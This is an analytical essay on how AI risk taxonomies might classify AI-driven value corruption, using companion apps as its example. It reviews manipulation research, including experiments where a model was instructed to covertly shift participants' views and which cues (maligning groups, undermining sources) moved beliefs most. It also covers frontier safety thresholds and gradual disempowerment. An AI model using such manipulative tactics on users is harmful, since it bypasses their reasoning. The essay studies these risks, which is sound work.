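Suppose the company surveys its users after three years, and one woman says that she feels in control of her life, that she could stop using the app and that nobody pressured her. Gabriel and colleagues take their conditions for valid consent from medical ethics: a person must be capable of consenting, free from control by others and adequately informed. She seems to meet the first two. The third is doubtful because nobody told her that the app might change what she cares about, though perhaps nobody at the company knew.

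Defenders of this view can reply that a survey is the wrong method. Gabriel and colleagues warn that self-reports may miss overreliance that users haven't noticed, and they recommend measuring behaviour and following people over time. Researchers can also examine users' conversations, as one study of disempowerment among users of the chatbot Claude did. The company might also switch the app off for a week and see how its users cope.

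This is a good reply if the harm is dependence. But the woman might spend the week reading, feel no distress, and still not call her friends, because they no longer matter much to her. A test for dependence would then detect no harm, even though her values had changed in the way that raised the concern. Dependence on the app may have led to that change, but the change can persist after the dependence ends.

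A second reply is that consent has to be continuous. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that accepting terms and conditions on the first day is enough, and they call for research on how to help users understand how a relationship with an assistant might change their values over time. A warning on the first day would certainly be an improvement. Later requests for consent are less useful because the user's values have already changed. If the company asked every month, she would care slightly less each time about what she was losing.

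The idea of a transformative choice, which Gabriel and colleagues take from the philosopher L. A. Paul, shows why the first answer isn't decisive either. People who become parents, a standard example, can't know beforehand what it will be like, and it changes the values by which they will judge it, so neither the earlier nor the later self is a neutral judge. Gabriel and colleagues raise the idea as a difficulty for advice. An assistant that argues people into parenthood may respect their reason and still interfere with what the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi calls their "revelatory autonomy", the right to find out through their own choices who they will become. The app's user had even less of this autonomy, since she became a different person without facing any such choice, and that could be her complaint, if she had one.

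Kirk and colleagues' third reply appeals to basic psychological needs. If people need human company to live well, the app may have harmed the woman whatever she now thinks of her friends. This gives a reviewer a standard that the app can't alter, and it is probably the most promising answer to the problem of the contented user. But it loses some of the neutrality that made this classification attractive. The reviewer has to tell a cheerful adult that she needs something she doesn't want, and has to distinguish her from someone who was always happiest alone.

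### Many small changes

Counting harms user by user can also miss harm to people who don't use the product. A small-town choir might have twenty members, five of whom use the app. None of the five is dependent on it, but singing with the others comes to matter a little less to them, and they start to miss rehearsals. By spring the choir has too few voices and closes. A reviewer who scored each of the five would record a trivial harm or none. The other fifteen have lost their choir, but the count leaves them out because they have no account with the company, rely on no chatbot and have made all their own decisions.

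Gabriel and colleagues do consider people like these. They write that a relationship with an assistant may be inappropriate because of its effects on others, such as friends and relatives who suffer when someone withdraws. They also include a societal form of self-actualisation harm, but it mostly concerns public opinion and democratic processes, and the town held no vote on how much a choir should matter. Their remark about core value systems is closer to this case, but it depends on a much larger change in how people regard machines.

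Kirk and colleagues recommend studying individual relationships alongside institutions, markets and cultures, much as aviation safety covers both the pilot's attention and the airline's organisation. Someone who holds this view can accept that a shift across millions of people needs a second entry elsewhere in the taxonomy, and still insist that the remedy is to change the product. If the company stopped tuning the app in ways that weaken its users' friendships, the five singers would keep coming and the choir would survive.

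Removing every small harm would remove their total, but this argument assumes that the company would find the small harms. A change in one singer may be too small to distinguish from the effects of a busy winter or a dull choice of music, so a developer who examines users one at a time would see no reason to alter the app. To detect the change, the company would have to compare large groups of users with similar people who don't use the app, and ask both groups about friendship over several years. A test for emotional dependence does not require a comparison group or long-term questions about friendship.

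## The view that it is a form of manipulation

Someone who classifies value change as a form of manipulation can judge a case by how the companion app influenced the user, without deciding whether her life has gone well. If the app lied to her about her friends, or kept her talking by exploiting her fear of being alone, it wronged her, even if she is content afterwards. This partly solves the problem of the contented user. On this view, a change in values belongs in a taxonomy of AI risks only if wrongful means caused it.

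### Process and outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the fullest statement of the idea. It divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way that a person can, at least in theory, resist. It is rational when it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulative when it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

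Persuasion can cause outcome harm, which comes from what the person ends up thinking or doing, and process harm, which comes from the method used. Manipulation causes process harm because it bypasses a person's reasoning, whatever she then decides. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the diet turns into an eating disorder.

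El-Sayed and colleagues focus on the process of persuasion, for several reasons. Companies already have rules about outcomes, such as bans on encouraging self-harm, but have mostly neglected the methods a model uses to influence people. Outcomes also vary from person to person. For example, counting calories helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight. People widely agree that manipulation is wrong but disagree about which results are bad, and a developer can start work on a model's methods without having to separate their effects from everything else that affects a user's life. Reducing manipulation should also lead to fewer bad decisions later. Long conversations also allow persuasion to proceed in steps too small to notice.

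That last reason comes closest to value change, but the paper defines both kinds of persuasion by their effect on "behaviours, beliefs, or preferences", which does not include values. Its map of harms includes a romantic companion that tries to keep a user talking by persuading her that nobody else cares for her as much. A reviewer could record a companion app here if it did something similar.

AI-induced value corruption could count as manipulation even if nobody at the company that built the system intended it. Philosophers often define manipulation as intentional, but El-Sayed and colleagues do not require intent in their definition for AI systems. The system's outputs need only be likely to convince people and likely to damage their decision-making. This definition suits an app whose engineers simply kept whatever made users stay longest.

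The paper's ranking of persuasive mechanisms fits this case less well. Deception and tactics such as threats, fearmongering and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own sense of reality) are at the top. Human-like traits, rapport and the arrangement of choices are in the middle, and personalisation is at the bottom, because fitting an honest argument to the listener leaves her autonomy intact. El-Sayed and colleagues offer the ranking only as a guide to what developers should fix first, and admit that it is "not an exact science". But most of what the companion app does falls in the lower part of the ranking. Remembering the name of a difficult manager counts as personalisation, and the app's warmth counts as rapport. They warn that rapport with a machine always risks deceiving the user, since the machine has no feelings to share, but a user who knows this may still enjoy the warmth.

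### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to judge whether a new model needs extra protection before release. Critical capability levels are points at which a model without safeguards could bring a heightened risk of severe harm. The new level, introduced in version 3.0, joined those for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented it as a practical application of the earlier work on mechanisms.

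A model reaches the level if it is manipulative enough to systematically and substantially change what people believe and do as they interact with it in "identified high stakes contexts", and if the likely result is additional harm "at severe scale". Nearly every phrase in this definition narrows what it covers. The wording is the same in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April.

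The level belongs to the part of the policy on misuse, which Google DeepMind defines as "threat actors" using a model's capabilities to cause harm. A government that ran thousands of fake confidants to unsettle a rival country would fit this definition. A company that tunes a chatbot for retention fits it poorly, and a model that shifts people's values during ordinary, well-meant use doesn't fit because no threat actor is involved.

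Google DeepMind requires the contexts to be high-stakes and identified beforehand. A vote or an investment is easy to identify. A chat about a bad day at work would hardly qualify, although several hundred such chats could change a user's view of friendship more than any single decision could. The requirement that the harm be severe in scale is harder to interpret, because Google DeepMind gives no number for it. The harm must also be additional to what would happen without generative AI. If ten million people each cared slightly less about their friends, the combined effect might meet this condition, or a reviewer might dismiss it as a change in taste.

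The phrase "over the course of interactions" is broader and leaves room for slow influence, so a tester could in principle study a three-year relationship.

Version 3.1 also introduced two tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control. Harmful manipulation has a critical level, which Google DeepMind labels "exploratory", but no tracked level. The policy also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to give early warning of severe harm, and a model that reaches one gets a closer assessment and a response plan. The policy has no level for manipulation that could do significant but not severe harm, though Google DeepMind's general safety practices still apply and the company may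 add more tracked levels later.

A reviewer from GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomed the tracked levels in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* because they address risks before they become severe. The reviewer complained, however, that the company never explains where "significant" ends and "severe" begins for weapons. Gradual value change, if it happens, would probably stay for years in the range that the tracked levels cover for other risks, so the lack of a tracked level for it matters more than it would for a sudden attack.

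The policy also recommends how well developers should guard each model against theft. For manipulation, the recommendation rose from Security Level 2 to a new "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. As in version 3.0, the justification is that harm from manipulation has a "lower velocity" and society can defend itself, so costlier security is not worthwhile. This is sensible for a propaganda campaign, which journalists and officials have time to expose, but weaker for a change in values. A slow change is harder to notice, and people who already share the new priorities have little reason to organise a defence against them.

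### The March 2026 experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested whether a model can manipulate people, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its nine studies, with 10,101 participants, covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first marked a position on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale measured support for a proposal in the policy studies, the division of an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one in the finance studies, and preference between two invented food supplements in the health studies. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which had been given a hidden goal of shifting their position in one direction. In about half of these chats, the researchers instructed the model to use particular manipulative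 techniques. In the others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.

Participants then marked their position again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up some of their bonus to donate, invest, or try a supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

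Akbulut and colleagues distinguish efficacy from propensity. Efficacy, their proxy for outcome harm, is how far people changed their positions or acted, compared with those who read the cards. Propensity, their proxy for process harm, is how often the model's replies contained any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency or attempts to make a person doubt their own perception.

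The table shows two measures of efficacy, as percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" includes only people who initially opposed the position the cards or the model favoured.

| Outcome | Domain | Cards | Model given only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
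| Changed sides | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money | Public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance. Among people who had no preference or already leaned towards the position it promoted, 49% moved at least half the remaining distance towards that position when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 17% of those who read the cards. It was least effective in health, where the researchers suspect that its built-in safeguards made its conversation dull and that the cards, which they wrote as reviews from ordinary users, were unusually persuasive. The differences in money committed were statistically reliable only in finance. Results from India also differed from the British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a finding from one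 country may not hold in another.

The researchers scored propensity, or how often the model used manipulative cues, only in the policy chats. There, 30.3% of replies contained such a cue when the model was told to manipulate and 8.8% when it was only given a goal. Yet the model changed people's minds at nearly the same rate in both conditions, and the small difference could be chance. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more.

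This is a problem for anyone who tries to detect dangerous influence by looking for manipulation. If a model influences people almost as much with less than a third of the cues, much of its influence probably doesn't depend on them, and may come instead from the information it offers or its readiness to answer every objection. A defender of the view can fairly reply that the model given only a goal was also manipulating people, because it concealed its purpose and argued for one side. But counting the eight cues would miss this sort of manipulation.

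Counting the cues was also difficult. Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to do it, which was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but matched human raters only 57% of the time on borderline ones. People who agree that manipulation is wrong apparently still disagree about which replies are manipulative. When experts labelled a few hard cases, they agreed with the language model only slightly more than chance would predict, and even less with lay raters.

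None of the studies measured lasting values. The researchers measured what they call belief straight after the conversation, as an attitude in the policy task and a preference in the other two. A participant who leaves the chat wanting the riskier fund may still care about security as much as before. The researchers list companionship and romance among the settings that others might study later. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory need not predict behaviour outside it, and writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test conversations about "deeply held personal beliefs" ethically. Such tests would come closer to measuring values, but they would also be harder to run ethically, because researchers can tell participants afterwards that a fund didn't exist, while it is less clear how they could restore a value that the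 conversation had changed.

### European law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans manipulative AI systems, but only when they meet several conditions. The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These must materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm to them or others, or be likely to. El-Sayed and colleagues quote these conditions from a 2023 draft. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the final text keeps the requirement of significant harm. It also applies that requirement to systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities.

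A case against the companion app would be hard to bring. The app does nothing subliminal, so a regulator would have to argue that tuning it for retention is a purposefully manipulative technique. The regulator also could not point to a single decision, because the user stayed at home on several hundred evenings and had a reason each time. It would help that the Act's preamble recognises harms that accumulate over time. But the regulator would still need to show that caring less about one's friends is a significant harm, and the user, who is content, could testify for the company.

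The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, covers the models behind such products. The code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the Act. It treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk that developers of the most capable models have to assess because its effects could spread through society. This gives developers a reason to keep assessing manipulation even if their own priorities change. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its main safety framework tracks, but the GovAI reviewer notes that the company has also published a separate document to meet its European and Californian obligations.

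Akbulut and colleagues observe that the Act and the code define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. For El-Sayed and colleagues, however, a chatbot that tries to frighten a user into a purchase harms her by the attempt, even if she buys nothing. Article 5 would probably not prohibit that failed attempt unless the same system was likely to succeed with someone else.

### Why the heading is useful

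A tester can look for manipulation before a model's release, but not for a change that takes three years to appear. The experiments show that the count of cues changes greatly with the model's instructions, so it is at least a rough measure of something. Responsibility is also fairly clear, because if a model makes users feel guilty for leaving, its developer can train it to stop. El-Sayed and colleagues also suggest adding instructions against manipulation to the prompt, paying people to try to provoke it, and building filters to detect it. Related safety filters have performed well with as few as 80 labelled examples.

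Classifying value corruption as manipulation, like classifying it as dependence, lets a regulator act without deciding which values citizens should hold. A chatbot that frightens someone into changing his values wrongs him in the same way whether he becomes more generous or less.

The view can also account for small effects. Akbulut and colleagues designed their studies around minor harms partly because causing serious ones would have been unethical, but also because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. A developer who removed a slight but constant pressure on every user might do more good than one who prevented a few dramatic deceptions.

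### Change without manipulation

The members of an allotment society might have spent years asking the same old man about blight on their tomatoes. Now they photograph the leaf and an AI assistant gives them the right answer in seconds. The assistant is honest and polite, and it sometimes suggests asking a neighbour. After a few seasons, the members see gardening as a private matter and asking for help as an imposition. They value helpfulness less than they did, even though a tester who read all their transcripts would find nothing wrong with the assistant's replies.

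Honest argument can have the same effect. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the strongest case that she owes her family no more than she owes strangers. It gives her the case and the best objections, and after thinking about both for a month, she is convinced. El-Sayed and colleagues would find no process harm in this exchange. Many people would say that values ought to change this way, though her parents might well consider the change corruption.

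The companion app's appeal rests largely on true facts, such as that it is available at midnight and never needs the user's help. The company could delete every flattering or guilt-inducing reply and the app would still draw people away from their friends, because it would still be easier than friendship.

A defender of the manipulation view can respond by widening the term. El-Sayed and colleagues note that the philosopher Michael Klenk disputes whether manipulation has to be covert, and he describes online manipulation in a paper's title as "sometimes hidden, always careless". If carelessness about a person's reasons is enough for manipulation, then a company that tunes a chatbot for retention, with no interest in whether its users have good reasons to stay, is manipulating them. But so are many advertisers and television producers, and the wider definition has less of the consensus that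 made the term attractive. Even the narrow version is "hard to sustain in practice", as El-Sayed and colleagues concede, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and also shames his client about her body.

The defender's other response is to accept the limit and say that if nobody deceived or exploited the gardeners, what they now care about is their own affair and does not belong in a taxonomy of AI risks. This position is principled, and it protects people from officials who would like to supervise their values. It also means that the taxonomy would not include a case where honest and helpful products led a whole country to care less about its neighbours.

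## The view that it is a structural risk

People who see value change as a structural risk look for its cause in the conditions under which companies compete and people live. On this view, fixing one product or punishing one person may achieve very little.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers on AI risk have often divided it into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus on "the last step in a causal chain", the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. The remedies then address only that step, through ethical guidelines,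 restrictions on dangerous tools and punishment for culprits.

They illustrate what this misses with the railways of 1914. On one well-known interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis of mostly defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, the trains contributed to the war while running as their designers intended. Dafoe (2020) makes the same point in *AI Governance* about the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, though it is hard to blame any one person or group for these effects.

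A structural perspective covers both how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect the technology. Existing incentives can contribute even to apparent accidents. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

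Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest a rough test, which is to imagine one person or company behaving better. A less malicious user would prevent many cases of misuse, and a more careful engineer would prevent many accidents, but a structural risk would stay about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

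### Three versions of the companion app

The companion app could come under any of the three headings, depending on facts that its users never see.

Suppose the company trains the app to maximise the time people spend with it, and nobody notices its users losing interest in their friends. This is an accident, because nobody intended the shift and the company could have prevented it with a different training objective. "Accident" is a slightly awkward label, since the app did what the objective rewarded.

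Now suppose the owner wants citizens to care more about order and less about tolerance. He has the app respond warmly when users praise authority and coolly when they defend dissenters, and over three years their politics shift. This is misuse because the owner intends the shift. Under a different owner, the same software would stop steering users.

Suppose ten companies each sell a companion app to a million people, and all of them know that the apps harm friendships. One company makes its app less absorbing, and within a year 900,000 of its users leave for its rivals. The company is now close to bankruptcy, and 9.9 million of the original ten million people still use an absorbing app. The case is structural because one company's good behaviour hardly changes how many people use absorbing apps.

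The conversations in the unnoticed shift and the crowded market could be identical, so a reviewer would need data on how users move between apps to tell the two cases apart. Whether the harm is structural also depends on the number of competitors. If one company bought the other nine, the harm would no longer be structural, because the company could make the app less absorbing without losing users to a rival.

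Real cases will often be mixed, because a company under pressure from rivals has little money to look for side effects. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, describes the Uber crash as both an accident and a result of bad incentives. One reader objected even to this description, arguing that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. Another comment under the post offers a finer scale taken from law: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and accident (which nobody could have been expected to foresee).

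On this scale, the unnoticed shift looks like negligence, since a company that measures so much about its users could have asked them about their friends. The companies in the crowded market act with oblique intent, because they know about the side effect and carry on. So some of those involved can be at fault even when a risk is structural.

### Value erosion

Dafoe's idea of value erosion describes how competition could undermine many values besides friendship. He begins with the race to build advanced AI, in which each competitor has a reason to cut corners on safety because caution takes time. He then extends the argument to any human value that conflicts with competitive performance, since intense competition gives decision-makers an incentive to sacrifice that value. His possible examples from the global economy are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly.

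Dafoe (2022), in the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, shows how companies can use this logic to defend themselves. In his notes for an appearance before Congress, Mark Zuckerberg planned to answer calls to break up Facebook by arguing that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. Dafoe fears that, over the long run, competition could spread organisations, countries or autonomous AI systems that lock in undesirable values. He again described the underlying mechanism in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He said that groups that don't adopt a more competitive group's ways eventually lose their resources to it.

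In "value erosion", "value" mostly means something worth having. If competition took away people's privacy while they still cared about it as much as ever, that would be value erosion without any change in their guiding principles. Value erosion could lead to value corruption in two ways. First, people might stop caring about what they rarely get. If they seldom spend evenings with friends, for example, those evenings might come to seem unimportant. This is plausible if, as psychologists believe, people partly infer their values from their own behaviour. Second, people who hold a value might lose money and influence to those who don't, so that it counts for less in society even if nobody changes their mind.

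A common objection is that centuries of technological progress and economic rivalry have left people richer and freer. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after some earlier revolutions, such as the adoption of farming. The gains since the industrial revolution may have come about because machines made human labour more productive and states needed educated, cooperative citizens. AI could change that by replacing labour instead of complementing it. This is a good answer to anyone who expects progress to continue by itself, but it concerns welfare and liberty and doesn't show that people's values will get worse. He also admits that because value erosion is slow, societies would have more time to respond but might never pay enough attention.

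### Culture without human hosts

A culture could also change for the worse because it no longer depends on people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well partly because they could not run without people. If AI systems take over human work and thought in all three, people could permanently lose their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues would consider an existential catastrophe. Their account of culture is the most relevant to value change because they define culture to include values as well as beliefs, practices, art and media.

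They treat a recipe, a custom or a moral principle as a variant that competes with others and spreads from person to person. Some variants spread because they help those who adopt them, while others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion. But all of them have needed human hosts, which has limited the damage they could do. A creed that told its followers to stop eating would soon die out because its followers would starve. Communities with less drastic but still very harmful customs have tended to lose out to others, and their customs have disappeared with them. People also steer culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and content moderation.

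AI could weaken these limits as it comes to make cultural products and choose which ones people see. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to favour ideas that AI systems can easily understand and pass on, or that benefit those systems. A moral idea might then spread because language models reproduce it readily, whether or not it helps anyone live well. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posted conversations and journalists' articles about Sydney entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. Kulveit and colleagues concede that Sydney did little harm. The case shows a pattern of behaviour passing between AI models, but there is no evidence that it changed anyone's values.

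AI could also speed up cultural change. Societies have slowly learned to recognise spam, online radicalisation and video game addiction. Kulveit and colleagues call these learned defences cultural "antibodies". If AI systems generate and test new cultural variants much faster than people do, harmful ones may spread before people have learned to resist them.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture thrives but loses influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and a wider reach while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. AI companions also fill the roles of colleague, adviser, partner and therapist. Kulveit and colleagues do not think this outcome is obviously bad, but they fear that people would be less able to correct a harmful drift in culture. In the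 more extreme outcome, an ideology hostile to human beings could keep spreading among AI systems even if no humans believed it.

The companion app is only part of the way towards either outcome, because its makers still need human customers and human tastes still decide which app survives. But the market selects for what appeals to one person at midnight, and a town that loses its choirs and friendships will not fail quickly enough to make the app less successful. The old limit still exists, but it may work too slowly to help.

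The contented user is a problem for this account too. Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want, and they acknowledge in a footnote that culture largely determines what people want. A culture that taught people to want artificial company, and then supplied it, would count as well aligned by this definition. They reply that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. Their reply is reasonable, but like the dependence view, it requires a standard of welfare that doesn't depend on what people currently want.

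### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios are too smooth because they rely on feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, regulation and open conflict. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. Institutions also differ, so the European Union, China and the United States may follow different paths instead of ending up in the same global condition.

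AI companions could also divide people. Some users will grow attached to them and defend them. Others may show reactance, the urge to restore a freedom they feel is under threat. Jedlička therefore expects some groups to become loyal to AI and others to oppose it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice and stop the process because the pressures reinforce one another, as when companies that profit from replacing people use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Using one system to correct another can also backfire. For example, a state that protected its citizens from harmful cultural change would gain power over how they understand the world.

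Jedlička's criticism is convincing for harms that people can see, such as losing a job. It is weaker for value change, because someone whose interest in her friends has faded may feel no threat, and so no reactance. Her friends might feel threatened, as might parents and teachers, so the drift is unlikely to go completely unopposed. Jedlička allows that a gradual scenario could run for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

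### Misalignment and systemic risk

Later schemes often keep the three-way division but rename two of the categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, according to who or what is mainly responsible. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that most real risks will combine these causes.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted, even if it works exactly as programmed. The term fits the unnoticed shift better than "accident" does, because the app was never broken. But it also changes where responsibility falls. Someone who calls the shift an accident will look for an engineer who should have taken more care, whereas Grey and Segerie attribute misalignment to the AI system itself and assume that the people involved had good intentions.

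In their scheme, systemic risks emerge as AI becomes part of larger social systems, without any single actor intending them. This category is close to "structural", but they list competition separately, among "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. The crowded market would therefore appear in two places, with the change in values under systemic risk and the race for users under amplifiers. Listing competition as an amplifier shows that it also worsens misuse and misalignment, but someone who reads only the systemic entry could miss competition, the cause that a regulator might be able to change.

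Grey and Segerie list value lock-in among their accumulative systemic risks, which build up from many smaller harms. The others are mass unemployment, concentration of power, the erosion of shared knowledge, and enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. They describe lock-in as freezing today's moral and political views before humanity has had time to improve them. The companion app is nearly the opposite case, because its users' values are changing. Values could first drift and then freeze, but a reviewer who found them still changing would have no obvious heading in the scheme to record it under.

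### Pathways instead of boxes

A reviewer can avoid some of these problems by describing how a harm comes about instead of assigning it to one category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) characterises each risk along seven dimensions, then maps the steps from a hazard through an event to its consequences.

The table applies Chin's dimensions to the three versions of the app. The ratings are illustrative and are not his own.

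| Dimension | Unnoticed shift | Political owner | Crowded market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Unintentional | Intentional | Unwanted but known |
| Competency: does the model succeed or fail at its task? | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Entity: who or what causes the harm? | Company and AI | Owner | Companies and AI |
| Polarity: one agent or several? | One | One | Several |
| Linearity: a simple chain or feedback? | Mostly a chain | Mostly a chain | Feedback between rivals |
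| Reach: does it affect outsiders? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order: direct or knock-on effect? | Knock-on | Direct | Knock-on |

The unnoticed shift and the crowded market are alike in most respects. They differ mainly in the number of agents, the feedback between them and what the companies know. Choosing between the labels "accident" and "structural" would hide the similarities. Chin notes that people often use "structural" for risks with non-linear causes, where small changes interact and feed back on one another. He recommends studying these risks with safety engineering methods that analyse a whole system, since traditional techniques suit simple chains of cause and effect.

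Pathway models may also help with the problem that value drift has no event, because Chin uses a standard definition of an event that includes a change in circumstances. In the crowded market, the hazard is a model very good at holding attention, and the event could be most companies copying the most absorbing app in the same quarter. People then spend more evenings at home, have fewer friendships, and finally value friendship less. Each step may need a different remedy, such as a new training objective for one company, a common limit for all of them, or support for clubs and choirs.

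However, a diagram like this can make a guess look like an established fact. Chin's models are qualitative, so they show how a harm could happen but not how likely it is. Many routes could lead to the same change in values, so a team that drew only one might monitor the wrong step.

### Who owns a structural risk?

Reviewers can easily end up calling a risk "structural" just because they have ruled out a faulty system and a malicious user. Each entry in a risk register needs an owner, but Dafoe himself writes that in these cases it is harder to find a single agent whose behaviour we could change. Each entry also needs a test, and nobody can run a pre-release evaluation on a market or a culture. A company could even use the label as an excuse, by arguing that if it didn't build the absorbing app, somebody else would.

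Defenders of the idea partly agree. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* presents structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, and warns that a separate category would have vague boundaries. In the comments on the post, one of its authors goes further and calls it "pretty unclear" what it would mean for a risk to come "mostly" from incentives. If so, a taxonomy could include a question about incentives in every entry instead of having a structural category.

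For the crowded market, though, the objection has a fairly good answer. The thought experiment about one company behaving better is a test that the structural explanation can fail. If a company made its app less absorbing and kept most of its users, that would be strong evidence that competition wasn't forcing the others to behave as they do, and they could no longer use it as an excuse. Responsibility for the risk can also be assigned to whoever can change the rules for all the companies at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to legislatures, agencies and courts, and say that within a country the main obstacle is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. The problem is harder between countries, because no authority stands above them.

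The answer works less well for the cultural change Kulveit and colleagues describe. They suggest tracking how much widely consumed content AI produces, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems become. These figures would measure people's contact with AI, but not whether their values have changed. Assigning responsibility is also more troubling here. A regulator can limit how absorbing a companion app is without telling anyone how much to value friendship, but a government responsible for a whole culture would have to decide which changes in its citizens' values to resist.

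## The view that it is a catastrophic risk in its own right

Wei Dai argued in a 2018 forum post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, that an AI system could corrupt people's values even if it did exactly what they asked, never deceived them and had no rivals. People who share his concern think value corruption should be a separate category in AI risk taxonomies, and that its worst forms are comparable in severity to human extinction.

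Proponents of a separate heading point to a gap in what safety researchers usually aim for. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano described his main concern as "intent alignment", meaning that an AI system "is trying to do what you want it to do". Wei Dai agrees that researchers have to work on this, but he objects to the assumption that the user poses no safety problem. If a system changes what a user wants for the worse and then serves her new wants, it is still aligned in Christiano's sense, so the headings for misaligned systems would miss the case. The headings for malicious users would miss it too, because she meant no harm.

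### Values outside their familiar range

Programs that learn from examples often fail in situations unlike those examples, a problem called distributional shift. A program that learned to recognise animals from sunny photographs may do badly on foggy ones. Such programs also have trouble with adversarial examples, inputs that someone has adjusted to cause a mistake. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein describes a small change to a picture of a bear that makes a classifier label it a truck.

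Wei Dai sees no reason to think human values are free of these weaknesses. He came to believe that people make sensible moral judgements only within a small range of situations, whose limits are hard to find, and often judge badly outside it. This is more worrying than what most people would accept, which is that their moral judgement has a few blind spots, like software bugs that appear in rare cases.

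One of his examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem to be conscious have evolved by accident. The player has to decide whether she may switch it off. Perhaps she may if she saves the game first, but it is unclear whether saving helps if she never means to resume it, or whether it matters that identical creatures live in another copy. Leaving the game running might also be wrong, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. Her instincts developed among people and animals, so they don't help her decide how to count copies.

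### Corruption that nobody intends

Wei Dai describes several ways well-meant AI could push people into unfamiliar situations. It could give them so much power so quickly, or change their circumstances so much, that their moral development can't keep up. For instance, parents who could choose a child's temperament would have no tradition to guide them. AI could also create options that are irresistible to some part of human motivation, such as much stronger versions of video games and social media.

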